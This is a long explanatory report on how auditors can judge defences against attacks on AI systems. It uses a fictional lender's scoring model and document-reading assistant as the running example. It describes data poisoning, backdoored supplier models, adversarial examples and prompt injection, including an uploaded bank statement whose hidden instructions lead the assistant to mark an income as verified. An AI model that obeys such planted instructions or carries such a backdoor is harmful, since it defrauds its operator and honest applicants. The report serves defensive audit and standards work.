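# Auditing defences against attacks on AI systems when there is no standard method

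## Attacks on AI systems and what a security audit checks

An AI system is a model together with the data, software, tools and interfaces through which people use it. Much of its security is ordinary computer security, such as encryption, passwords and software updates. The rest concerns attacks that exploit what a model has learned from data. Researchers call the study of these attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

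A security audit is an independent examination of whether a claim about a system's protection holds. Auditors have long done this for conventional IT, where they can compare their findings with published standards. No comparable standards exist for most attacks on learned behaviour, but companies and regulators still want an auditor's opinion.

### A lender with two AI components

Ostrey Credit is a fictional company that makes personal loans. Its scoring model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely they are to default. Ostrey automatically approves applicants with a low estimate and declines those with a high one, and an underwriter decides the cases in between. The company trains the model in-house on records of past loans and retrains it every quarter.

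Ostrey also runs an assistant, a large language model (a program that generates text) licensed from a supplier. The assistant reads the payslips, bank statements and employers' letters that applicants upload, looks up passages in Ostrey's lending policy and writes a summary for the underwriter. It can also mark an income as verified in the loan file. Vassilev and colleagues would call the scoring model predictive AI and the assistant generative AI. The two share only some weaknesses.

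*Data poisoning* means manipulating the data a model learns from or retrieves to change its behaviour. It can degrade the model's performance overall, change its answers in a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears in the input. A fraud ring that got doctored repayment records into Ostrey's training data could teach the scoring model to rate the ring's later applications as safe.

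ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, limits the term "data poisoning" to training data, while CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still a draft, also applies it to data that a model consults while running. Tampering with a passage in the policy library that Ostrey's assistant consults is therefore data poisoning under the CEN-CENELEC definition, but an auditor using ETSI's could leave the library out of scope.

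*Model poisoning* is tampering with a pre-trained model or component that others build on. Ostrey's licensed assistant, for example, could arrive with a hidden tendency to write favourable summaries of applications that carry some agreed mark. Vassilev and colleagues report that the effects of poisoning can persist through safety training, in which developers try to train unwanted behaviour out of a model.

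An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model err. The best-known cases come from computer vision, where altered images led models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. An Ostrey applicant could slightly change a few declared figures until the scoring model's estimate dropped below the approval threshold. This differs from ordinary fraud because the attacker chooses the alteration for its effect on the model, and a change too small to sway an underwriter may be enough.

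*Prompt injection* threatens the assistant. A language model receives the developer's instructions and outsiders' text as one run of text, so an attacker can place instructions in the part they control to make the system act against its intended use. The injection is direct when the attacker enters the instructions as a user, and indirect when the instructions are in material that the system reads. An applicant could upload a bank statement containing instructions that lead the assistant to mark the income as verified. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes nearly the same case in recruitment, where hidden text in a CV gets the candidate through an automated screening.

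*Confidentiality attacks* extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. An outsider who queries the scoring model many times might work out whether a particular person was among Ostrey's past borrowers, or build a working copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify most of these attacks under "privacy", so an auditor will see both terms.

Adversarial examples, prompt injection and confidentiality attacks target a system in use, so they may show up in its logs. Poisoning often happens during training or earlier, at a supplier, so the model may already be damaged by the time an auditor arrives. ETSI expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

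### Why patches and access control do not settle the matter

A conventional vulnerability is usually in a specific piece of code that handles a case wrongly. A developer corrects the code, and anyone can check whether a given machine runs the corrected version. SQL injection is the standard example. Attackers typed database commands into the fields of web pages, and the database executed them. Developers learned to use parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate, so the database cannot treat a visitor's input as a command, whatever it contains.

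David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or marking which part of the text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that organisations should manage it as a continuing risk.

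Ostrey could still patch, in a sense, by blocking documents that contain phrases from known attacks, but an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The supplier could also retrain the assistant on examples of the attack. That would probably make similar wordings less likely to succeed, but nobody could tell by inspecting the new model how the retraining had affected its response to different ones. ETSI seems to expect this difficulty, since it requires developers to provide security patches only "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they can't.

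Access control falls short because the attacker often already has access. Ostrey wants strangers to upload documents, and an applicant who injects instructions uses the same upload page, with the same permissions, as every honest applicant. Confidentiality attacks can also consist of permitted queries. Vassilev and colleagues note that a model may leak training data through its answers even if cryptography protected that data throughout training. Access control doesn't change how the model responds to permitted input, but it does determine who can edit the repayment records or replace the model file, and a limit on the number of queries slows down anyone who needs thousands of them.

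The auditor also cannot find the weakness by reading the model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to inspect weights for vulnerabilities the way they can inspect open-source code. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of a file, for the model components they pass on. If the hash matches, Ostrey can be confident that it has the file its supplier released, but the hash will also match if somebody poisoned the model before the supplier computed it.

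Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt exists that triggers it. How long an attacker would need to find that prompt is a separate question, and they hold that testing before release can make the search take more effort than many attackers will spend. "Resists prompt injection" can therefore mean only that a system resists to some degree, and somebody has to specify that degree.

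### The parts of an audit

Ostrey asserts that only underwriters can open applicants' documents, a *claim* that involves no machine learning. The *audit criterion* is the stated requirement the auditor judges the evidence against, here Ostrey's access policy with its list of permitted roles. The *procedure* is the work the auditor does, such as comparing the list of live accounts with the staff register and trying to open a document from an account that should not have access. That work produces the *evidence*, which here is the two lists and a record of the refused attempt. In the *conclusion*, the auditor states whether the evidence meets the criterion, for a named system and a named period.

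Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article for IT auditors, describes assurance as an independent evaluation against "predetermined audit criteria". Setting the criteria in advance matters because an auditor who chose them after seeing the evidence could pass or fail anything. But the article also treats the criteria as something to tailor to each system and its stakeholders, and recommends recognised frameworks and openness about the choice to guard against inconsistency. These measures help readers see what the auditor did, but two auditors could still set different criteria for Ostrey, in advance and in good faith, and reach opposite conclusions about the same assistant.

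Auditors also have settled ways of gathering evidence, which the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of listed companies, describes in its audit-evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Suppose Ostrey screens its loan records for suspicious entries before each quarterly retraining. The auditor can ask the data engineer how the screening works (inquiry), read the screening logs and sign-offs (inspection), and watch the engineer run the screening (observation). The auditor can also independently rerun the screening on last quarter's records and compare the results with Ostrey's (reperformance).

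These methods differ in the strength of the evidence they provide. Inquiry reveals only what someone believes or wants the auditor to believe. Inspection is better, provided the logs were kept over time and not written shortly before the audit. Observation covers only one day, when the engineer knew that an auditor was watching. Reperformance is usually the strongest method, and it suits the scoring model well. Compact suggests running previously processed applications through such a model again and confirming that the scores and decisions are the same. Reperformance suits the assistant less well because a language model can word its answer differently each time, and the auditor must then decide which differences matter.

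If the screening misses records that a careful attacker has poisoned, an auditor who reperforms it perfectly will miss them too and report a perfect match.

Auditors ask about two kinds of effectiveness when they test a control, which is any technical or organisational measure an auditor can test. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would achieve its aim when it works as described. It has *operating effectiveness* if it did work as described over a period. Compact lists both under the testing of controls. In conventional IT, design effectiveness is often quicker to assess, because long experience has shown which designs work.

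Ostrey's phrase filter presents the opposite difficulty. Suppose the auditor can establish from the logs, beyond reasonable doubt, that the filter checked every uploaded document for twelve months without an outage. Its operating effectiveness is then excellent, but if David C is right about rewording, its design effectiveness against a determined applicant is poor. An audit report that covered only the filter's operation would be accurate but could badly mislead its reader.

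### Encryption and prompt injection compared

The trouble with design shows most clearly when the same auditor examines two claims by Ostrey in the same week.

| | "We encrypt applicants' documents" | "Our assistant resists prompt injection" |
|---|---|---|
| Audit criterion | A published encryption standard | No published equivalent; someone has to write one |
| Procedure | Inspect the settings and a sample of stored files | Submit test documents that contain injected instructions |
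| Evidence | Settings and files that match the standard, or do not | The share of attempts that succeeded |
| Conclusion | Ostrey conforms, or does not | A percentage with no agreed meaning |

The Advanced Encryption Standard, a common choice, specifies the one correct output for every key and block of data, so a program that produces any other output contains an error. An auditor need not be a cryptographer to use the standard, because cryptographers have already dealt with its design. The auditor still has to check whether Ostrey applied the standard where it says it did and whether it protects its keys.

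Vassilev and colleagues attribute the contrast to proof. Cryptographers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so people adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. This slightly overstates the role of proof in cryptography. Nobody has proved the Advanced Encryption Standard unbreakable, and confidence in it rests largely on more than twenty years of public attempts to break it. The more useful difference for an auditor is that experts agree on the cryptographic specification, and a program that meets it will continue to do so. Neither is yet true of defences against attacks on learned behaviour.

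Compact's own worked example, about a different fictional lender, has the same asymmetry. For encryption, the auditor examines about five to ten data-handling operations and checks that encryption was applied correctly. For attacks on the model, the article tells the auditor to perform adversarial testing "to observe its behavior" but does not say which behaviour would count as a failure.

Suppose the auditor submits 200 test documents to Ostrey's assistant and 6 of them lead it to mark an income as verified. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach their goal, is 3%. A fraud ring can apply more than once, and if each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better. Another auditor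 using a different 200 documents might have measured 30%, or zero.

### Three things that may be missing

"No standard method" for auditing protection against these attacks may mean that no rule prescribes a defence, that experts have not agreed on a test, or that nobody has set a pass mark. For encryption, an auditor can usually point to a prescribed algorithm, known inputs to run through it, and a requirement that every output match. For prompt injection, the prescribed defence, the agreed test and the pass mark are all missing, though each in a different way.

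A required defence is a measure that the system must have. ETSI requires developers and operators to design AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it. Ostrey may choose a filter, a differently trained model or a human check on every verified income. An auditor cannot fault Ostrey merely for picking one of these over another, so the auditor has to judge whether the choice was good enough, which is again a question of design effectiveness.

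An agreed test is a procedure that different auditors would carry out in the same way. Tests exist, but there is no agreement on which of them to use. Vassilev and colleagues list several, including AgentDojo, a framework for measuring how vulnerable AI agents are to prompt injection. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, ETSI has also described test methods and metrics for machine-learning systems, including their security. Vassilev and colleagues complain that published results on defences against poisoning and adversarial examples routinely cannot be compared, because researchers start from different assumptions and methods. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the procedure for assessing conformity with ETSI's own baseline standard was still in development.

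Even if everyone adopted AgentDojo, there might still be no pass mark, the result that separates acceptable from unacceptable. Vassilev and colleagues reasonably decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the application. At Ostrey, a 3% attack success rate might be tolerable while an underwriter compares every verified income with the original document. If the assistant released the money directly by marking an income as verified, the same rate could ruin the company.

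An auditor facing all three gaps can report what a test measured, but needs to supply their own criterion to judge the system "protected" or "not protected". Other claims about Ostrey do come with a criterion. For example, ETSI requires developers and operators to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan for the AI system, and an auditor can establish whether Ostrey has such a plan and has tested it through the usual inspection and observation.

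## What laws and standards require, and what they leave open

Article 15(5) of the AI Act is the EU rule that deals most directly with attacks on learned behaviour. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the category includes creditworthiness assessment, so Ostrey's scoring model is high-risk if Ostrey lends in the EU. Ostrey developed the model and runs it under its own name, so Ostrey is the *provider*, the party that has to meet Article 15(5).

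It is less clear whether the assistant is covered. Ostrey could argue that the assistant only prepares papers for an underwriter, but a tool that marks incomes as verified has some influence on who gets a loan. A careful auditor would treat it as covered until a lawyer advised otherwise.

### Article 15(5), clause by clause

The article opens by requiring high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", but it doesn't specify how resilient they must be.

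The wording also fits some attacks badly. An Ostrey data engineer who falsifies the repayment records is hardly a third party. An outsider who works out the names of past borrowers has not altered the scoring model's use, outputs or performance, although the article later lists confidentiality attacks by name. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, prEN 18282, covers the second case. Its definition of AI cybersecurity comes from a recital (part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act), which also covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties".

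The next sentence of the article requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". A filter that satisfies the law at one lender could therefore fail to satisfy it at another, so an auditor has to read Ostrey's risk assessment before judging any of its defences.

The final sentence, which has most of the detail, requires solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. All of these are attacks except model flaws, which are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

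The article's list does not name prompt injection. A lawyer could argue that it falls under adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", because an assistant that follows instructions in a bank statement has plainly made a mistake. Two other entries fit Ostrey's assistant only loosely. The article ties data poisoning to the training data set, which excludes the policy library, and model poisoning to pre-trained components "used in training", whereas Ostrey uses its licensed model without further training. An auditor who checked only for the listed attacks could miss most of what threatens the assistant. The opening duty of resilience would still apply, because it is not limited to a list of attacks.

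The Act does not define the five verbs. Two of them have definitions in CEN-CENELEC's draft: to "detect" is to identify attacks or attempted attacks, and a "control" limits, contains or manages their consequences over time. That is narrower than the auditor's sense of "control", so "containment" is a clearer name for it. On an ordinary reading, the verbs would apply to poisoning of Ostrey's scoring model roughly like this:

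- **Prevent:** Ostrey checks where repayment records come from before it trains on them.
- **Detect:** An analyst looks for groups of borrowers whose records are suspiciously alike.
- **Respond:** Ostrey suspends automatic approvals once it suspects an attack.
- **Resolve:** Engineers remove the doctored records and retrain the model.
- **Contain:** A ceiling on automatic loans limits the loss while nobody has noticed anything.

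Only the first of these is meant to keep attacks out. The other four help only if an attack gets through or nearly does. The article therefore gives an auditor a legal reason to examine response and recovery, even when nobody can say how well prevention works.

"Where appropriate" qualifies only the list of measures, not the opening duty of resilience. Some omissions are easy to defend. Ostrey trains its scoring model from scratch, so it has no pre-trained component to protect. But suppose Ostrey leaves out detection of poisoned records because the available tools are expensive and raise many false alarms. The article gives no rule for deciding whether detection is inappropriate in this case or Ostrey is just saving money. Ostrey makes the first judgement, an auditor or a public authority may disagree, and a court would make the final decision. The practical course for an auditor is to check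 that every combination of attack and verb in the list has either a measure or a written reason for its absence.

Article 15(5) does not prescribe a test or a pass mark. Another paragraph of the article requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but it does not mention cybersecurity by name.

### When the duty begins

Ostrey has some time before the Act's high-risk requirements apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to The Legal 500, the recitals attribute the delay partly to the late arrival of technical standards, but the legislator did not link the new dates to the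 publication of any standard. The requirements will therefore apply on those dates even if the standards are late again.

A transitional rule may matter more to Ostrey than the dates. A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It is debatable whether Ostrey's quarterly retraining counts as such a change. The company would presumably argue that it doesn't, because the inputs, method and purpose stay the same. If that argument held, a model in service in November 2027 could stay outside Article 15(5) for years. Before using the article as a criterion, an auditor should therefore establish when the system entered service and what has changed since.

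### The draft standard behind the article

European lawmakers often leave technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Using these standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that applies it gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For Ostrey, such a standard could define "appropriate" in terms an auditor can check.

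CEN-CENELEC wrote prEN 18282 for this purpose and released it for comment in May 2026. The contents list, principles, scope and definitions are free to read, but the measures are in the paid text. According to the contents list, a provider first determines the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the result.

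Clause 10 covers the measures in separate parts for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Each part has a heading for every verb in Article 15(5). This grid of attacks and verbs, which the article implies, would give auditors a common layout for their working papers.

The draft covers generative AI under a single heading, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", with no separate entries for prevention, detection or response. The text under that heading takes up about a page at most. The draft does define direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act never mentions. But it gives much less visible structure to the attack that most threatens Ostrey's assistant than to the attacks on its scoring model.

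Clause 11 covers verification and testing. Its headings address the points in a system's life that trigger a test, resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker. One heading under adversarial testing concerns assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions matter because testing Ostrey's filter against an attacker who knows nothing about it reveals little about how it would perform against one who has studied it.

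The clause ends with "Acceptance criteria", the closest thing to a pass mark in any of these documents. According to the scope statement, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If the final standard did that, an auditor could measure Ostrey's assistant against a requirement that Ostrey had not chosen. But the acceptance criteria are on the same page as two other testing topics and the start of the next clause. The page has room for a rule on how providers should set thresholds, but probably not for a threshold for every attack and type of system. It is unclear from the heading which of these the draft contains.

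The draft also has no normative references, which are outside documents that a user must follow to comply. A standard that relied on an outside test procedure would normally list it as one. Any compulsory test must therefore be in the draft's own text, and clause 11 is about three pages long.

Clause 12 is easier for an auditor to work with. Its headings require documentation of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, technical measures and testing, and instructions for use. An auditor can ask for each of these, check its date and compare it with the system in operation. If Ostrey's threat document never mentions uploaded bank statements, the auditor can record that as a finding without running any attack.

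### Alternatives without guarantees

The draft opens with four principles that govern how to read the rest. According to Principle 3, AI security techniques are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every system. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can use alternative measures if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

Ostrey would probably need this. It cannot inspect the data its supplier used to train the assistant, so it cannot screen that data for poison. It might instead remove the assistant's power to mark incomes as verified and have an underwriter do it. The auditor would then have to judge whether Ostrey really could not screen the data and whether the substitute addresses the same risk. Principle 3 requires a justification but does not itself require the alternative to work as well as the technique it replaces.

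A provider could abuse this by calling anything costly unattainable. But if a standard made an immature technique compulsory, providers would install it and auditors would confirm that it was there, when the money might have done more good elsewhere. A written justification at least gives the auditor something to dispute. It is most useful when it names the technique Ostrey rejected, the evidence against it, and what would make Ostrey reconsider, such as a supplier offering access to its training records.

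In Principle 4, CEN-CENELEC holds that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and describes the aim as proportionate, evidence-based mitigation "in line with the state of the art". Ostrey could therefore conform to the standard and still suffer a successful attack, so such an attack would not by itself show a breach of the standard. The state of the art also changes, so a defence that was reasonable in May 2026 may look negligent two years later.

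### After the enquiry

A draft European standard normally goes from public enquiry to a formal vote and then to publication. In Germany, CEN-CENELEC's draft was open for comment until 15 July 2026. That month, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development. No result of the enquiry had been found by early December.

prEN 18282 may be published without the usual formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up delayed AI standards, which lets them skip that vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. It is not yet confirmed whether they will do this for prEN 18282. If they do, the first edition could contain defects that commenters had already pointed out, and an auditor would do well to find out what they were.

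The timeline of EN 18286, a sister standard on quality management, gives a rough idea of when prEN 18282 might be ready. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. Its enquiry was due to start within weeks of October 2025, it was published by the end of July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would appear around February 2027 and be cited that spring, some months before Ostrey's duty begins. This estimate extrapolates from one case, and the Commission could decline to cite the standard.

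In the meantime, an auditor should not accept one standard in place of the other. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) makes clear that the presumption of conformity from EN 18286 concerns Article 17, on quality management. Ostrey could therefore apply EN 18286 in full and still have no presumption for its resistance to poisoning.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, calls on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request concerns procedure and does not judge any measure. It still matters for audits, because a standard that defines what "appropriate" means in practice does part of the legislator's job.

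### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, another European standards body, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. The standard contains 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to disposal. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. But because the text is finished, Ostrey's auditor can use any of its provisions as a criterion now.

In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Developers shall ensure that the models and systems they release "have been tested as part of a security assessment process". The organisation that deploys a system "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed with support from Developers". Both "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". Another provision requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations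 on released models that they intend to use, so Ostrey cannot rely on its supplier's test report alone.

None of these provisions specifies which attacks to simulate, how many attempts to make or what success rate is tolerable. If Ostrey's staff tried five injected documents on the assistant before launch, Ostrey could claim to have tested it. An auditor who thought that inadequate would have to explain why without a figure from the standard. The provisions are a little more specific about the recommended evaluations, saying that developers should check that a model's outputs do not let users reverse engineer its training data or gain "unintended influence over the system".

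The provisions on incidents are firmer. Developers and operators must have and test both an incident management plan and "an AI system recovery plan". Operators must also adapt their disaster recovery plans "to account for specific attacks aimed at AI systems". Ostrey would not meet that requirement with a general plan for a flooded server room, even a well-rehearsed one.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that operators "ensure that a known good state can be restored". Ostrey could therefore conform by having a recovery plan and testing it in some way, even if it had no clean copy of the scoring model to restore. Similarly, it requires operators to log system and user actions but only recommends analysing the logs for anomalies. An auditor who wants evidence that Ostrey could notice an attack and recover from it should adopt both recommendations as audit criteria and agree this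 with Ostrey beforehand. The standard also doesn't specify how often to test a plan or which attack to rehearse.

ETSI intends a companion document, TS 104 216, to provide the missing assessment guidance. EN 304 223 already refers to it in the present tense as guidance on how to evaluate systems against the standard, but its publication is unconfirmed. It appears to be the assessment procedure that Wired-Gov reported as unfinished in January 2026.

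### Guidance from ISO, NIST and the EU code of practice

ISO/IEC 27090 is a planned international standard on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's draft takes its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090 and, as of May 2026, cited it as a draft international standard, a late stage before publication. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance, so it will help an auditor judge whether Ostrey has considered the right threats, but even the final version will not set requirements that Ostrey can pass or fail.

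In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been adapting two of its existing tools to AI. One is its general Cybersecurity Framework, which sets out outcomes such as detecting, responding to and recovering from attacks. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the framework's outcomes to AI. These outcomes describe what an organisation should achieve but leave the method open.

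The second tool is a set of *control overlays*, which are selections from NIST's catalogue of security controls, tailored to particular uses. NIST's August 2025 plan includes separate overlays for generative AI assistants and predictive models, so each of Ostrey's systems would have one. The overlays may be the more useful of the two tools for auditors because the catalogue already includes procedures for assessing each control, although those procedures do not set a pass mark for resisting attacks. Both tools were unfinished when NIST first published them, so an auditor should check for the latest version before using either as a criterion.

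On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies also published ten voluntary practices for AI incidents, which Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin summarise. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take while a developer is training or evaluating it. Ostrey could borrow their structure, but they don't cover an applicant who submits a doctored bank statement.

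The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns companies further up the supply chain. Its security measures apply to signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These companies commit to stating which attackers they intend to withstand, protecting unreleased model weights, guarding against insiders and checking that the protection works. These measures are mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. The code also calls for safety measures to hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training, but it sets no figure for how well they must hold up.

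If Ostrey's supplier has signed the code, its security measures might make it harder for an intruder to tamper with the model before delivery, but they do little about instructions in the documents that Ostrey's applicants upload. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied to model providers since August 2025, and The Legal 500 notes that the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

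### A count of the gaps in three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an attempt to measure how much such documents leave open. Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers read three documents line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a UK data protection toolkit for AI, and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could compromise security, then rated each concern for probability and severity and sorted it by cause.

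The team found 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Agreement between the researchers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection of the concerns, and the team dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

The headline figures deserve less trust. The study reports that the NIST framework leaves 69% of identified risks unaddressed, ALTAI 75% and the UK toolkit 80%. By the study's own definition, these percentages are the share of recorded concerns that the team rated high or extremely high, not the share of all security risks that a framework misses. They also do not match the study's counts by severity, which give about 63% for NIST, 61% for ALTAI and 63% for the UK toolkit, leaving almost no difference between the three. The text also gives a second NIST figure of 56%, and one of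 the tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

The design also has limits. The experts saw only a subset of the concerns, the ratings rest on judgement, and the team did not investigate whether organisations that followed the frameworks suffered more or fewer attacks. Several of the incidents the team uses as illustrations, such as the 2015 Anthem data breach, happened before any of the three documents existed. The team acknowledges that these documents were never meant as security standards, but objects that organisations use them as if they were.

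The sorting by cause is more reliable, and its totals do add up to 136. Sixty concerns involve a process the document does not define well enough to carry out, and another 33 involve ambiguous wording, together about two-thirds of the total. For example, the NIST framework refers to "acceptable limits" without specifying them, and the UK toolkit refers to "appropriate" technical measures. The study predates prEN 18282 and EN 304 223 and does not assess Article 15(5), so its findings are not direct evidence against them. But "appropriate" is also the central word of Article 15(5), and Principle 4 relies heavily on "state of the art".

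### What the texts specify for each attack

The table below draws on Article 15(5) ("the Act"), CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 ("the draft") and ETSI's EN 304 223 ("the baseline"). An entry for the draft means only that its contents list has a heading on the subject. Under "Pass mark", "None" means neither the Act nor the baseline sets one. The draft's acceptance criteria could change that entry in any row. The baseline requires tested incident and recovery plans for all five attacks, so the last column lists only what the other two texts add.

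| Attack | Named defence | Named test | Pass mark | Response duty beyond the baseline's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Baseline: check and sanitise data; record the origin of public training data. Draft: own part of clause 10 | Draft: poisoning resistance testing | None | Act, where appropriate; draft heading |
| Model poisoning | Baseline: secure supply chain; hashes for model components. Draft: own part of clause 10 | Baseline: re-run evaluations on released models. Draft: poisoning resistance testing, which may cover models as well as data | None | Act, where appropriate; draft heading |
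| Adversarial examples | Baseline: check and sanitise inputs. Draft: own part of clause 10 | Draft: adversarial testing | None | Act, where appropriate; draft heading |
| Prompt injection | Baseline: check inputs; grant only the permissions the system needs. Draft: one general heading on generative AI | Baseline: recommended check for unintended influence. Draft: no heading of its own | None | The Act does not name the attack; the draft has no separate response heading |
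| Confidentiality attacks | Baseline: controls on outside access, such as limits on query rates. Draft: own part of clause 10 | Baseline: recommended check for reverse engineering. Draft: confidentiality testing | None | Act, where appropriate; draft heading |

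## The known defences, attack by attack

The standards leave Ostrey to choose its own defences, and researchers have published many. A few come with a mathematical guarantee of what an attacker cannot achieve if certain assumptions hold. Most come only with test results, and an attacker who has studied a defence may do much better against it than the test attacks did.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial training is the usual defence for a model like Ostrey's scoring model. The engineers take a batch of past applications, search for the small changes to each one that push the model furthest towards a wrong answer, and train the model to answer correctly on the altered versions. They repeat the search for every batch because the model's weak points change as it learns. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only training that repeats the search as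 the model learns has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers. Training on a fixed set of old attacks does not generalise to new ones.

Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Auditable AI Systems* that adversarial training gives no formal guarantee of stopping every attack. The method also slows training, especially when the search for adversarial examples is thorough. A weaker search saves time but leaves the model vulnerable to strong attacks. Many defences of this kind also make the model less accurate on benign inputs.

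An auditor learns little from the statement "We use adversarial training" until Ostrey explains which changes the search could make and how thorough it was. If the engineers let the search alter only declared income, by up to 5%, the auditor has no reason to expect protection against an applicant who alters their length of employment.

Randomised smoothing gives up some accuracy in return for a proof. Ostrey makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to every figure in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common outcome. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common outcome has a share pA of the copies and the runner-up has a share pB, the outcome cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the certified radius

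R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. The size of an alteration is its straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each figure.

The proof works because noise makes the shares change slowly. If an attacker shifts the application by a distance d, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts by d, and it largely overlaps the original when d is small compared with σ. For any model, Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall by at most d/σ and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most d/σ. The runner-up therefore cannot catch up until 2d/σ equals the original gap between Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB), and solving for d gives the formula.

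Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies of an application go to an underwriter while 10% get automatic approval. The radius R is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Ostrey can only estimate the two shares, so a proper certificate uses cautious values and includes a confidence level. If the 90% came from 1,000 copies and Ostrey wanted 99.9% confidence, the radius would shrink to roughly 0.56.

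The radius of 0.64 can be interpreted only in Ostrey's own units. Suppose Ostrey scales its inputs so that one unit is one standard deviation across applicants, which for monthly income is €1,500. The radius then covers a change of up to €960 in income if the applicant changes nothing else. If the applicant changes four figures by equal scaled amounts, it covers only up to €480 in income and 0.32 standard deviations in each of the other three.

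A real attacker has little reason to stay inside that radius. The interest in small changes comes largely from computer vision, where an attacker wants an altered image to look normal to a person. But no underwriter looks at the applications that Ostrey approves automatically, so an applicant can overstate their income by €2,000 as easily as by €200. The formula also treats every figure alike, although living costs are far easier to invent than repayment history. The proof covers only whether the outcome is stable, so if the smoothed model wrongly approves a fraudulent application, the same calculation certifies that approval as stable.

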